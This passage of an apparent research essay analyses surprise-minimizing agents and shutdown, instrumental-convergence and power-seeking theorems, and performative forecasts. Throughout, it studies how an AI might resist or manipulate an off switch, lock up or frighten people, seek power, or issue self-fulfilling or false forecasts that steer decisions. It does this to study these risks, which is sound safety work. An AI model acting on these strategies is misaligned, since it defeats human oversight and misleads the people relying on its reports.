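*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two effects "termination bias" and "survival bias". *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, includes a pair of tasks that test for them. In both tasks, the agent can move between two states until time runs out or enter a third state, which ends the episode. Each step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with either built-in bias does well on one task and badly on the other.

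SMiRL's agents ended games of Doom and Tetris early, which resembles shutdown but isn't quite the same. In Doom, ending the game led to a restart, after which the agent would face more surprises. Berseth and colleagues removed the early exit instead of penalizing it, so the experiments don't show what a surprise minimizer would do with a real off switch.

The appendix to *SMiRL* does include a useful check on the simulated humanoid, whose episodes could end when it fell. If its rewards had been positive, it might have stayed on its feet just to keep collecting them. Berseth and colleagues therefore also trained it with episodes of fixed length. It still fell less on the cliff and the pedestal, so the length of the episode doesn't explain those results. (On the treadmill, the hardest of these tasks, training had difficulty.)

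### How a change of units can reverse the sign

The humanoid's rewards could have been positive because its joint angles and speeds are continuous, and a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. For example, suppose an agent keeps Ashby's water bath steady, with temperatures that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1°C. Measured in degrees, the curve is narrow and tall enough that the average reward is about +1.3 bits per step, so the agent gains by staying on. If the thermometer reports thousandths of a degree instead, the same bath gives an average reward of −8.7 bits, and an unscored off state becomes attractive.

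The bath is unchanged, and an agent that can't end the episode would behave as before. The conversion subtracts the same amount from the reward at every step, like the shift in the theorem. Omitting a constant from the reward formula can also affect whether an agent shuts down. SMiRL's reward for continuous states omits one from the bell curve formula, which raises the reward by 1.3 bits per step for each variable in the state. With 20 variables, this adds more than 26 bits per step in favour of staying on.

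The sign of the estimated entropy can also change during training. In a Doom scenario with continuous pixel values, SMiRL's estimate was 19.9 for a random agent and −23.4 for the trained one. An exit that added no surprise would have looked better than continuing to the random agent, but worse to the trained one. A designer who tested only the untrained agent could have concluded that it would never resist being switched off.

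### What changes when the off state has a score

Kostrikov and colleagues solve the problem by treating the end of an episode as a state like any other, with a reward that the agent learns from the expert's example. If r is the reward for each step spent there, the end is worth γr/(1 − γ) instead of zero. (They found it more stable in practice to let the algorithm work up to this value gradually.)

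A surprise minimizer would score being off by the probability that its built-in expectations assign to that state. If the probability is 1/2, each step spent off adds 1 bit of surprise. That is more than the 0.2 bits per step behind the wall, so the agent has a reason to stay on. Without a wall, next to a neighbour who causes 2 bits of surprise per step, it would prefer to be off at any probability above 1/4. Whether it accepts a shutdown therefore depends partly on how much surprise its neighbour causes.

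The designers have to fix the score for being off in advance. If the agent learned it from its record, as SMiRL does for other states, the protection would fade. After 998 steps on, the visit-counting model gives "off" a probability of 1/1,000, so the first step spent off would carry about 10 bits of surprise. After a thousand steps off, the next would carry about 1 bit, and after 100,000, about 0.014. An agent that planned far enough ahead would foresee that being off also becomes unsurprising.

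Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tested fixed scores on an active inference agent. It lives on a grid of five by five cells with two sources of food that are sometimes empty, loses one unit of energy per step and dies at zero. Its built-in expectations treat all living states alike and give death a probability of one in a million. The researchers show that, for consistency, being dead must then carry a total cost of about 1,382 (in nats, the units of the natural logarithm). They compared three values:

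- With a cost of zero, the agent rated a state near death above one with full energy, so its own objective rewarded starvation.
- With a cost of 100, it avoided death but still moved about. This would be consistent with expecting to be dead 37% of the time.
- With the consistent cost of 1,382, it survived much longer, kept to a much smaller part of the grid and became almost completely predictable whenever its energy ran low.

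The rest of the paper uses 100 because it gave the most informative behaviour. The differences almost vanished for an agent that nearly always picked the best-scoring action, because the penalty for death then shifted the scores of all its actions by nearly the same amount. An off switch within reach would be different, since only one action would shut the agent down.

Some target variables give the off state a score without anyone intending it. If the objective is to keep the state of the world predictable, and surprise is still summed after shutdown, the neighbour keeps adding 2 bits per step and the agent can no longer do anything about it. Such an agent might resist shutdown until it had stopped the neighbour's disturbance, and then not object. If an agent is instead scored on its observations, shutdown can end the sum because there is nothing left to observe.

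Setting the score so that the agent has no preference about being shut down is hard. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and are otherwise competent. In the simplest case, the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Thornley proves that, under six conditions on its preferences, an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one.

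The wall example shows how this works. Suppose the agent expects to pay 210 bits over a thousand steps if it stays on, and a press has a probability of 50% if it does nothing, 10% if it interferes and 90% if it presses the button itself. If being off costs nothing, these options cost 105, 189 and 21 bits, and the agent presses. If being off costs 1 bit per step, they cost 605, 289 and 921, and it interferes. It would accept up to 316 bits of extra surprise to do so, and more with a longer horizon. *The Shutdown Problem* makes the general point that a more patient agent will bear greater costs to manipulate the button. (One of Thornley's conditions is that the agent doesn't care about the manipulation as such. A surprise minimizer does care, as far as tampering with a button is surprising, but only up to that amount.)

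The agent is indifferent at some score between these two cases. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) finds solutions that rely on such indifference brittle. If avoiding the button is even slightly worse for the agent than ignoring it, the agent lets people switch it off. But if avoiding the button is slightly better, perhaps because the agent can use its parts for something else, the agent avoids it. And if the designers keep adjusting the score so that the agent stays exactly indifferent, the agent's preferences often no longer determine what it does.

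### The person who might press the button

A shutdown is one event, followed by whatever value the off state has. A person who might press the button at any time is a source of surprise for as long as the agent is on. If the chance of a press is 1% at every step, the uncertainty adds about 0.08 bits of surprise per step. The press comes after 100 steps on average, so the total is about 8 bits. Scheduling the shutdown for a known time would remove those 8 bits, but removing them doesn't justify a struggle that adds 60 bits.

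If each step in the off state carries 1 bit of surprise, however, the agent's main reason to remove the person is to avoid being switched off. Over a thousand steps, it expects to spend about 900 off, and each of those carries 0.8 bits more than a step behind the wall. The prospect of a press therefore adds about 720 bits, ninety times as much as the uncertainty does. An agent that locked this person up to stay on would do the same to someone whose plans it knew to the minute.

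An agent that survives for long may also come to think the person is unlikely to shut it down. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI becomes ever more confident that it is safe, even if it isn't, because it only sees the histories in which it has survived. Suppose an agent starts out thinking it equally likely that there is no risk and that there is a 1% chance at each step of someone pressing the button. After 500 steps without a press, it gives the second hypothesis a probability of only about 0.7%. It then expects less surprise from the person, so it has less reason to act against them. It can still believe that something it has never tried, such as attacking the person, would get it switched off.

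*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes a way to give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. A robot is unsure what a person wants, so the person's decision to switch it off is evidence that its planned action would have been bad. The robot therefore has an incentive to leave the switch alone if the person is rational. A pure surprise minimizer wouldn't benefit in this way, because its objective doesn't include what people want. A person's decision to switch it off would give it no information about how well it is doing.

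*The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that Vincent Conitzer proposes an agent whose primary goal is to be switched off. A surprise minimizer with an unscored off state would be like that by accident. Martin and colleagues suggest using such an agent so that it destroys itself once it is competent enough to do so, before it can improve itself any further. They also note that a suicidal agent would be a safety risk and would need a relatively safe way to end itself. If the agent in the example could not switch itself off, it would gain from anything that made people do it, as long as this caused less than 210 bits of surprise. Frightening them might well be the way that causes the least surprise.

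Another approach is to make the expectations conditional. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the example of a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat it, but can still prefer to drop it once asked. Built-in expectations can have the same form, with the agent expecting to be off with 99% probability after a press and on with 99% probability otherwise. Staying on after a press, or switching itself off without one, would give the agent about 6.6 bits of surprise per step, so it does neither.

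But the agent still isn't neutral about whether someone presses the button. Once the button is pressed, being off adds 0.0145 bits of surprise per step. If nobody presses it, being on adds the same amount plus 0.2 bits from the neighbour's noise through the wall, so the agent would gain by getting someone to press it. The designers could balance the two by adding exactly 0.2 bits to the surprise of being off, but the balance would last only until the neighbour's noise changed.

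## What general results on instrumental convergence add

The case for suppression has so far depended on one kind of objective and on invented numbers. Philosophers and computer scientists have also tried to prove what capable agents would tend to do whatever their goals are. Their theorems fall short of showing that almost any such agent would have reason to control or remove unpredictable people, a result that would presumably apply to a surprise minimizer too. Some of the theorems are evidence against suppression.

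### A lean towards certainty

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if we knew nothing about its desires. Gallow randomly assigns each world (a complete way things could turn out) a number for how much the agent wants it, independently of the numbers for other worlds. The agent then picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by how probable the act makes each world. With N acts available, a "bias" towards one means the agent picks it with a probability above 1/N.

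Random desires are equally likely to favour either of two acts, so there is never a bias between them. With three or more acts, those that leave less to chance can be more likely to be favoured. Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, each of two others leads to one of two worlds with equal probability, and all five worlds are different. The strength of the agent's desire for each world is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

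The expected utility of the certain act then also has a standard deviation of 1. Each coin toss averages two draws, which evens out the extremes, so its standard deviation is only 1/√2, or about 0.71. The certain act is therefore more often far above the other two, and also more often far below them. It is the best of the three with probability

1/4 + arcsin(2/3)/(2π) ≈ 36.6%,

compared with 31.7% for each coin toss. It is the worst 36.6% of the time as well, but that doesn't matter to an agent that can choose something else.

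In general, the standard deviation is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, which Gallow uses to measure how little an act leaves to chance. For an even lottery over n worlds, this quantity is 1/√n and the entropy is log₂ n bits, so an even lottery that leaves less to chance also has lower entropy. An agent with random desires leans slightly towards the low entropy that a surprise minimizer pursues directly.

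Gallow finds two other biases, towards keeping one's present desires and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources, the other goals usually listed as convergent.

### Whether the lean is a reason to eliminate people

A reader asked whether this implies a bias towards eliminating other agents, since the world would be more predictable without them. Gallow gave four reasons for caution, but they carry different weight when predictability is the agent's final goal.

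The bias can be very small. As Gallow puts it, someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't at all likely to say 500,000,000. Under the theorem, no act can be best more than 50% of the time, because the best act has to beat every rival and it beats any single rival only half the time. Below that limit, the bias can be large. If an act with a certain outcome has a thousand rivals, each an even lottery over 1,024 separate worlds, it is best about 46% of the time, compared with 0.1% if there were no bias. For a surprise minimizer, the size of the bias is irrelevant because its objective isn't drawn at random. If elimination offered the least expected surprise, the agent would choose it every time.

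Gallow also points out that "leaving less to chance" refers to the whole of history, which may not be what a surprise minimizer keeps predictable. Suppose a coin toss decides in which of two equally quiet rooms a SMiRL agent will spend an episode. The toss leaves one bit of history to chance, but the agent has no reason to avoid it, because it starts with an empty record and either room becomes normal equally fast. The neighbour with the fixed routine is the reverse case, because once the agent knows the routine, nothing is left to chance, yet SMiRL still counts 2 bits of surprise per step. If the target variable includes what the neighbour does, a SMiRL agent can have a stronger reason to interfere than Gallow's bias provides. If the variable covers only what the agent's sensors register, most of history doesn't count.

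The objection that applies best to a surprise minimizer is that a world without people could be very predictable, but trying to bring it about could leave a great deal to chance. A plan to eliminate humanity would have to respond to what people do at each stage, and people may be harder to predict when something is trying to kill them. This surprise counts directly against the minimizer's goal, like the 60 bits from the struggle with the neighbour, and lower surprise afterwards doesn't always make up for it, even over a long horizon.

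The last reason is that the bias towards having more choices may count against removing other people. In Gallow's example, an agent can take each day's prize or wait for the next, and the game ends when it takes one. With five prizes, random desires rank the first one highest a fifth of the time, so the agent waits on the first day with a probability of 80%. Other people tend to give an agent decisions to make, so a future without them might contain fewer choices. But a surprise minimizer doesn't value choices for themselves. By Ashby's law it needs a range of responses to disturbances, and it could have that range on a planet without people.

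The bias towards options that lead to further choices also differs from a drive to survive. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again if it survives. An agent with random desires that commits to a plan in advance will probably play. With one bullet in six chambers, each round produces an average of 0.65 bits of surprise, so a surprise minimizer would prefer the safe option, unless being dead isn't scored for surprise.

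### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Gallow varies the agent's desires and studies single decisions or short sequences of them. The best-known theorems on instrumental convergence are about agents that move around a world indefinitely. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, in which a world has a finite number of states, each state has a reward, and the agent's actions determine the probability of each next state. The paper holds the states and probabilities fixed and varies the rewards.

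"Most reward functions" has a special meaning here, based on all the ways a reward function's values can be assigned to different states. One action tends to be optimal compared with another if, for every reward function, at least as many of these assignments favour the first action as favour the second.

For example, an agent might have to settle permanently in one of four end states, either switched off or in one of three rooms. If only the long-run average reward counts and the four rewards differ, "off" has the highest reward in exactly a quarter of the possible ways to assign those rewards to the states. In the other three quarters, the agent does best to stay on. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves a lower bound of three quarters for a similar toy world, where the earlier theorem guaranteed only half. In Pac-Man, where a player who stays alive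 can reach thousands of end states, dying at once would be the best choice under perhaps only one reward function in a million.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over reward functions, of how well an agent can do from there. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, it can expect 2/3, and with three it can expect 3/4. Their theorems say that an action tends to be optimal, and to bring more power, when the options it leads to include a relabelled copy of the options the alternative leads to. (The exact conditions also restrict how the agent can reach those options.)

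This supports the claim that many agents would avoid being switched off. Its implications for other people are much less clear. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care enough about the distant future tend to gather resources to the detriment of others, but say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why seeking power leads agents to disempower others.

One of their examples even suggests restraint. In a room with a vase, optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because that would reduce the available options. Killing a neighbour is also irreversible, while an agent that waits can still kill the neighbour later. So in a simple world where the neighbour never gets in the way, most reward functions would favour waiting. A surprise minimizer scored on the state of the world could be an exception, because every step of waiting adds surprise.

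The theorems also apply least well to worlds where the question about disturbances arises. They assume the agent sees the full state, which Rhinehart and colleagues' agents did not. Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness can make the required symmetry between sets of options hard to satisfy, and unpredictable people are a source of irregular randomness. Turner and colleagues also updated the 2021 version of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* to point out that optimal policies can be very different from the policies real systems learn.

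### From most objectives to one

A surprise minimizer has one objective, with a known formula. Suppose the four end states are being switched off, a dark room, a room overlooking a fenced goat and a room overlooking a free one, and that they cause 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 2 bits of surprise per step, respectively. These numbers are invented, and the off state gets 0 because surprise isn't counted there. This agent minimizes surprise by switching itself off.

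Three quarters of the ways to reassign the four values would make the agent stay on, as the theorem implies. But some of those assignments describe an agent that is more surprised by a dark room than by a free goat, and such an agent isn't a surprise minimizer. If the designers instead decided that being off causes 1 bit of surprise per step, the agent would prefer the dark room because of that new value, not because of what most reward functions favour.

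SMiRL fits the framework even less well. Its reward for a state depends on what the agent has seen before, so a "state" in the theorem would have to include the agent's record. One formula then determines the rewards for all possible records, and the rewards would no longer follow that formula if they were freely reassigned.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the general objection that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Shuffled values would matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with them. Thorstad gives the example of someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible actions greatly increases the number of shuffled value systems that favour crime, but it doesn't make this person more likely to commit a crime.

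The objection removes a bad argument that surprise minimizers would suppress disturbances, but it isn't very reassuring. Thorstad expects capable agents to learn what people value. He reports asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused, giving moral reasons. An agent that maximizes log p(state) could understand those reasons just as well, but nothing in its objective would make it act on them.

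Thorstad also tests the counting of options with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the off state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in, so designers could make agents safe by telling them about it. Someone might reply that a clever agent would see that these states are much the same, but then the number of states doesn't predict what the agent will do, and the argument that it would avoid a single off state loses its support.

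A surprise minimizer would judge Dreamland by how predictable it is, so a Dreamland with a single quiet state would suit it as well as a large one. As with an off switch, if its score still covered the rest of the world after it entered, it would have a reason to deal with the neighbour first.

Even a sound argument that agents would seek power might not show that they would cause a catastrophe. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents with many goals, that they would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown doesn't establish the third claim. It helps explain why an agent already trying to take over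 would resist being switched off, but not why it would want to take over.

A pure surprise minimizer is more likely to pursue what it wants than an agent with other values that could hold it back. It would refrain from a robbery only if the robbery would cause more surprise than it prevented. But pursuing some power still doesn't imply disempowering everyone, much as suppressing some disturbances doesn't imply suppressing every source.

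### When more power is attractive

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "a non-trivial grain of truth" in the idea that power is a convergent goal. Tarsney describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives each final outcome a probability. A position gives more power than another if its set contains everything in the other set and more. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, since it keeps every option and may gain a better one. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, almost any agent that maximizes expected utility will choose the more powerful position, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

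(Tarsney assumes that utility depends on the final outcome. SMiRL can meet this condition if an outcome includes the whole sequence of states, because that sequence determines every reward.)

In real choices, one position rarely offers everything that the other does. An agent that locks up its neighbour can guarantee a quiet street, but it may lose the chance that the neighbour will repair its roof. Tarsney proves that unless we know more about an agent's goals, no definition of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts which one the agent is more likely to choose.

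The proof compares two kinds of power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. A position with a "veto" lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. A position with a "boost" lets the agent raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12 and leaves each of the others at 1/12. An agent that is easy to please values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0. Its expected utility is 1 with the veto and 11/12 with the boost, so it takes the veto. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. Its expected utility is 1/9 with the veto and 1/4 with the boost, so it takes the boost.

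A surprise minimizer can be easy or hard to please, depending on its target variable. If it sits in a dark room and is scored only on its observations, it is easy to please, because almost anything can happen outside without affecting its score. It mainly needs to prevent the few outcomes in which someone opens the door. A SMiRL-like agent scored on everything the neighbour does is hard to please. A neighbour with four possible actions can produce 1,048,576 different sequences over ten steps, and only four of them repeat a single action throughout. This agent must bring about one of very few outcomes, which takes much more control over the neighbour.

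Tarsney's result is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would tempt most agents that maximize expected utility, unless they already have very good prospects or would have to give up a lot to get it. The first exception covers the agent in a well-shielded dark room, because it has little surprise left to remove. The agent that needs the whole world to be predictable has much more to gain. But Tarsney adds that in a world with many powerful agents, where none can hope for anything like absolute power, the convergence of goals may be of relatively little use for predicting how they will behave.

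Power in this sense doesn't always come at someone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. If one of them were a surprise minimizer, the others wouldn't surprise it as long as they reliably said nothing, but they would if they sometimes suggested a topping.

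### Theorems that start from a given goal

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) analyzes an agent with a fixed utility function rather than a random one. It divides the world into regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of how much it values the final state of each. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region but could extract resources there, without lasting loss, that would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy then takes action in that region to gain resources. The same holds if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the benefit elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. If it cares a lot, it will probably reshape the region to suit its preferences.

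An agent in a dark room could therefore still harm people by taking their electricity, or their building materials for its wall, if these resources improved its score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares allow that the agent might trade with people instead, but only while trade gains it more than force would.

We can learn little from their model about whether an agent would suppress people for being unpredictable. Every region follows a fixed rule, and the agent knows in advance what its actions will do, so nothing could surprise it. The utility function also depends only on the final state, so a struggle along the way would lower the agent's score only by using up resources. A surprise minimizer would also count how unpredictable the struggle was.

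Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, replies to Gallow with an argument that needs no probabilities over goals. Suppose an agent regards its goal as settled, would lose something if people overrode it, and sees no benefit in being corrected. If its goal doesn't depend on those people's welfare, any chance that they will override it lowers how much of the goal it can expect to achieve. Other things being equal, the agent is therefore better off if they are less likely to override it. Clark concedes to Gallow that this argument identifies an incentive but doesn't predict what the agent will do, because it doesn't establish how strong the incentive is. Whether the agent removes the people, obeys them, makes itself indispensable or influences them depends on the drawbacks of each option for the agent.

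The argument applies to a surprise minimizer only if an override would add to its surprise. Being switched off wouldn't add any if the agent's surprise isn't scored while it is off. If an override does add surprise, the incentive concerns the people who can override the agent, who may be a tiny part of the population. The agent wouldn't have to harm them, since it could make an override less likely by persuading them never to use that power.

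## Whether systems scored on prediction gain a reason to make people predictable

Designers can reward low surprise without meaning to build a surprise minimizer. They often train a forecaster by scoring it on the probability it gave to what happened. If its forecasts don't affect events, it can raise its score only by learning. But people act on forecasts, and a forecaster that can change what they do could also raise its score by making them easier to predict.

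### What an accuracy score rewards

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is strictly proper if a forecaster that can't influence the outcome expects its best score only from reporting what it believes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The quadratic score is twice that probability, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast.

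The logarithmic score, like SMiRL's reward, is surprise with the sign reversed, so even an honest and well-informed forecaster scores better on average when the outcome is less random. In natural logarithms, accurate forecasts of 50/50, 25/75 and 99/1 score −0.693, −0.562 and −0.056 on average. Under the quadratic rule, they score 0.5, 0.625 and 0.98. Every strictly proper rule that treats all outcomes alike follows this pattern, because the expected score of an honest forecast is a convex function of the probabilities and is lowest when all outcomes are equally likely.

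### Forecasts that change the outcome

Researchers call a prediction performative if announcing it affects what happens. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the true probability becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

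Three forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, become exactly true because they are announced. These are called fixed points, and Oesterheld and colleagues treat them as the standard of honesty because readers can rely on them.

Under the logarithmic rule, announcing 10% or 90% has an expected score of −0.325, and announcing 60% has −0.673. The best report is about 97%, which makes a run 94% likely and has an expected score of −0.252. The best report on the calm side is about 5.5%, with an expected score of −0.301. The AI would therefore do best by exaggerating the danger and causing a near-certain run, even though it could have made an honest forecast of 10%. This incentive arises without any hostility toward the bank, because in this formula an announcement can make panic slightly more certain than calm.

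Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are worlds with a single fixed point where some other report scores better, even if the world dampens the forecast's influence. If the world's response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome zero probability. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the best report under the quadratic rule and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

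With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as the designers like. But the stakes then become very uneven, so an error near 2/3 might matter vastly more than the same error near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even a forecaster that reports only fixed points would still prefer some to others, and with two outcomes it would favour either the highest or the lowest.

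*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit that is more likely to catch larger misreports. In one of the paper's models, the true probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. Suppose an event starts with a 70% chance, which moves a quarter of the way towards the forecast. Without an audit, the best report under the quadratic rule is 80%, which raises the chance to 72.5%. An audit with a moderate penalty lowers the best report to 75%. Chan proves that under any strictly proper rule, no penalty, however large, completely removes the exaggeration unless the event is certain, impossible or exactly 50/50.

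In Chan's other model, confident forecasts make the event less certain, as when voters stay home because their candidate seems sure to win. The forecaster then understates its confidence, which keeps the election easier to predict. This is weaker evidence of manipulation because Chan counts any departure from the original probability as a misreport, even though announcing that probability in this model makes it wrong.

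Chan proposes paying the forecaster a flat fee and relying on the audit alone. That could work for a human expert, but Chan sees no obvious way to impose the audit's penalty on an algorithm. The audit also requires somebody to have a good idea of the true probability.

### Steering a decision

When a forecast changes the outcome it predicts, asking for conditional forecasts instead can sometimes make a correct answer possible. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of Covid-19. If officials respond to a forecast of many cases with social distancing, which prevents them, and to a forecast of few cases by doing nothing, which lets cases rise, no single forecast can be right. But a forecaster can say what would happen with distancing and without it. If the forecast affects cases only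 through the officials' decision, each of these conditional forecasts has one correct answer.

The forecaster may still lack a reason to give it. Officials take only one of the two courses, so only one of the conditional forecasts gets a score, and the forecaster can influence which. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). A decision-maker wants a certain outcome and can choose between two actions. The first achieves it with 50% probability, the second with 25%. The forecaster knows these probabilities and is paid according to the logarithmic scoring rule.

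If the forecaster reports honestly, the decision-maker takes the first action, and the forecaster expects a score of −0.693. If it falsely reports that the first action has only a 20% chance of success, the decision-maker takes the second, and the forecaster expects −0.562. The lie raises the forecaster's expected score by 0.131 and halves the decision-maker's chance of success. It is also hard to detect from the forecaster's track record, because nobody tries the first action and the forecast for the second is accurate.

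The conflict arises only when the better action is less predictable. If the first action had a 90% chance of success, an honest report would score −0.325 and the forecaster would have no reason to lie. But Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can prevent every such conflict for a single forecaster if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast. A rule that favoured the outcomes people want would avoid the problem, but someone would have to specify those outcomes.

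### Whether training would find these strategies

A trained system won't necessarily find a forecast that would score well. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* explores this problem through characters who argue about a machine that learns to predict anything. An intern says that several forecasts could make themselves true, so the machine must somehow choose among them. A mathematician objects that the learning algorithm only moves forecasts closer to past outcomes, so the machine might cycle through forecasts without ever settling on a self-fulfilling one. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders profit from knowing what others don't and so could be rewarded for making the world more chaotic. Demski didn't intend any of the characters to be right about everything.

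John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that self-fulfilling forecasts don't arise by default. A stock analyst about to write that a share is overvalued may realize that the column will lower the price, and look for a claim that will still be true after publication. That check is an extra step beyond forecasting, and a machine without it would treat its own forecasts like any other fact about the world.

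In the comments, Lukas Finnveden traced the disagreement to how the machine is trained. If the training data is a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, no forecast can change the data it is scored on, and Finnveden agreed with Maxwell. If the machine forecasts real events and is scored on what happens next, training favours versions that exploit their influence on those events. Maxwell accepted that this was closer to reinforcement learning, which was not the design the post was about.

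Vanessa Kosoy's comment describes how forecasts could change the world without any such strategy. Suppose that whenever a machine forecasts A, A follows 99% of the time and B follows 1% of the time, while a forecast of B always comes true. The machine doesn't account for the effect of its forecasts. It estimates how often each outcome occurs and forecasts them at random in those proportions. If it starts by forecasting B half the time, B happens in 50.5% of rounds, so it forecasts B slightly more often, and eventually it forecasts only B. The outcome is then perfectly predictable, although the machine never searched for a way to make it so. But if forecasts of B also failed 1% of the time, the machine would keep forecasting each outcome about half the time.

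The bank example behaves similarly under repeated retraining. If the AI starts at 50% and then always announces the probability that its last forecast produced, its forecast falls to 10%. If it starts at 70%, its forecast rises to 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend this kind of training, which treats the world's response as fixed at each update, because it leads to honest forecasts. The starting point determines which honest forecast the AI reaches, even if another would score better.

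Hudson lists four routes by which a system could nevertheless come to exploit its influence:

1. The system searches over possible forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score, either by design or because it has learned to search.
2. Something other than gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting a model in small steps to reduce its error) selects among systems. Developers might keep the variants that score best in use, or customers might buy the most accurate product.
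3. The system learns only from historical data, but what it has learned generalizes badly once it can influence events and knows it.
4. Developers build powerful systems by some method that doesn't rely on gradient descent at all.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a pure predictor is myopic, meaning that it makes each forecast as good as possible and never makes one worse so that later ones will be easier. Such a predictor wouldn't turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its later forecasts. Myopia doesn't prevent the problem in the bank example, though, because a single forecast is enough to cause the run.

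In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose to rule out more by training a predictor on a fixed dataset and preventing anything its forecasts cause after deployment from affecting its training or the choice of its successors. They prove that training is then unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, assuming that such predictors are rare to begin with and that training doesn't happen to concentrate on them. The proposal blocks the second route directly but only makes the third unlikely, since a predictor could still acquire the wrong tendency by accident.

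### Evidence about people

Companies have a commercial reason to go beyond announcing forecasts. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, describe how a platform could predict what its users will do and then nudge them towards the prediction. They split the expected squared error into

noise + (shift + bias)² + variance of the model.

The bias is the average outcome minus the average prediction, and the shift is how far the platform moves the average outcome.

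Their scenario is a ride-sharing platform that wants to sell risk scores to an insurer and measures risk by how much drivers use its app at the wheel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of drivers averages 10 minutes an hour and the model predicts 14. If the noise is 9 and the model's variance is 1, the error is 9 + 16 + 1 = 26, where 16 is the square of the 4-minute gap. The platform now sends these drivers more notifications until they average 14 minutes and differ less from one another, so that the noise falls to 4. The error drops to 5 even though the model hasn't improved, and the drivers are now more dangerous.

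The surprise minimizers discussed so far reduced the mismatch between model and world by learning, and needed action only to lower entropy. In this scenario action does both, because the shift makes drivers fit a mistaken model and the drop in noise makes them more alike. The insurer probably wouldn't notice this from its own randomized tests, because the manipulated drivers would be spread evenly across the groups it compares. It would find out only when the scores predicted other drivers less accurately.

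The scenario is fictitious, and Shmueli and Tafti don't present evidence that any platform has done this. They cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a system rewarded for clicks does best by changing users' preferences so that they become more predictable, and that people with extreme political views are easier to predict. In that argument, predictability is a means to more clicks. Keeping people curious about new things could also be more profitable for a recommender.

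In simulations, a program can make people's behaviour more regular if its reward favours regularity. The electricity-pricing program with SMiRL's reward did this to simulated office workers, but its designers had added the surprise term to its reward themselves.

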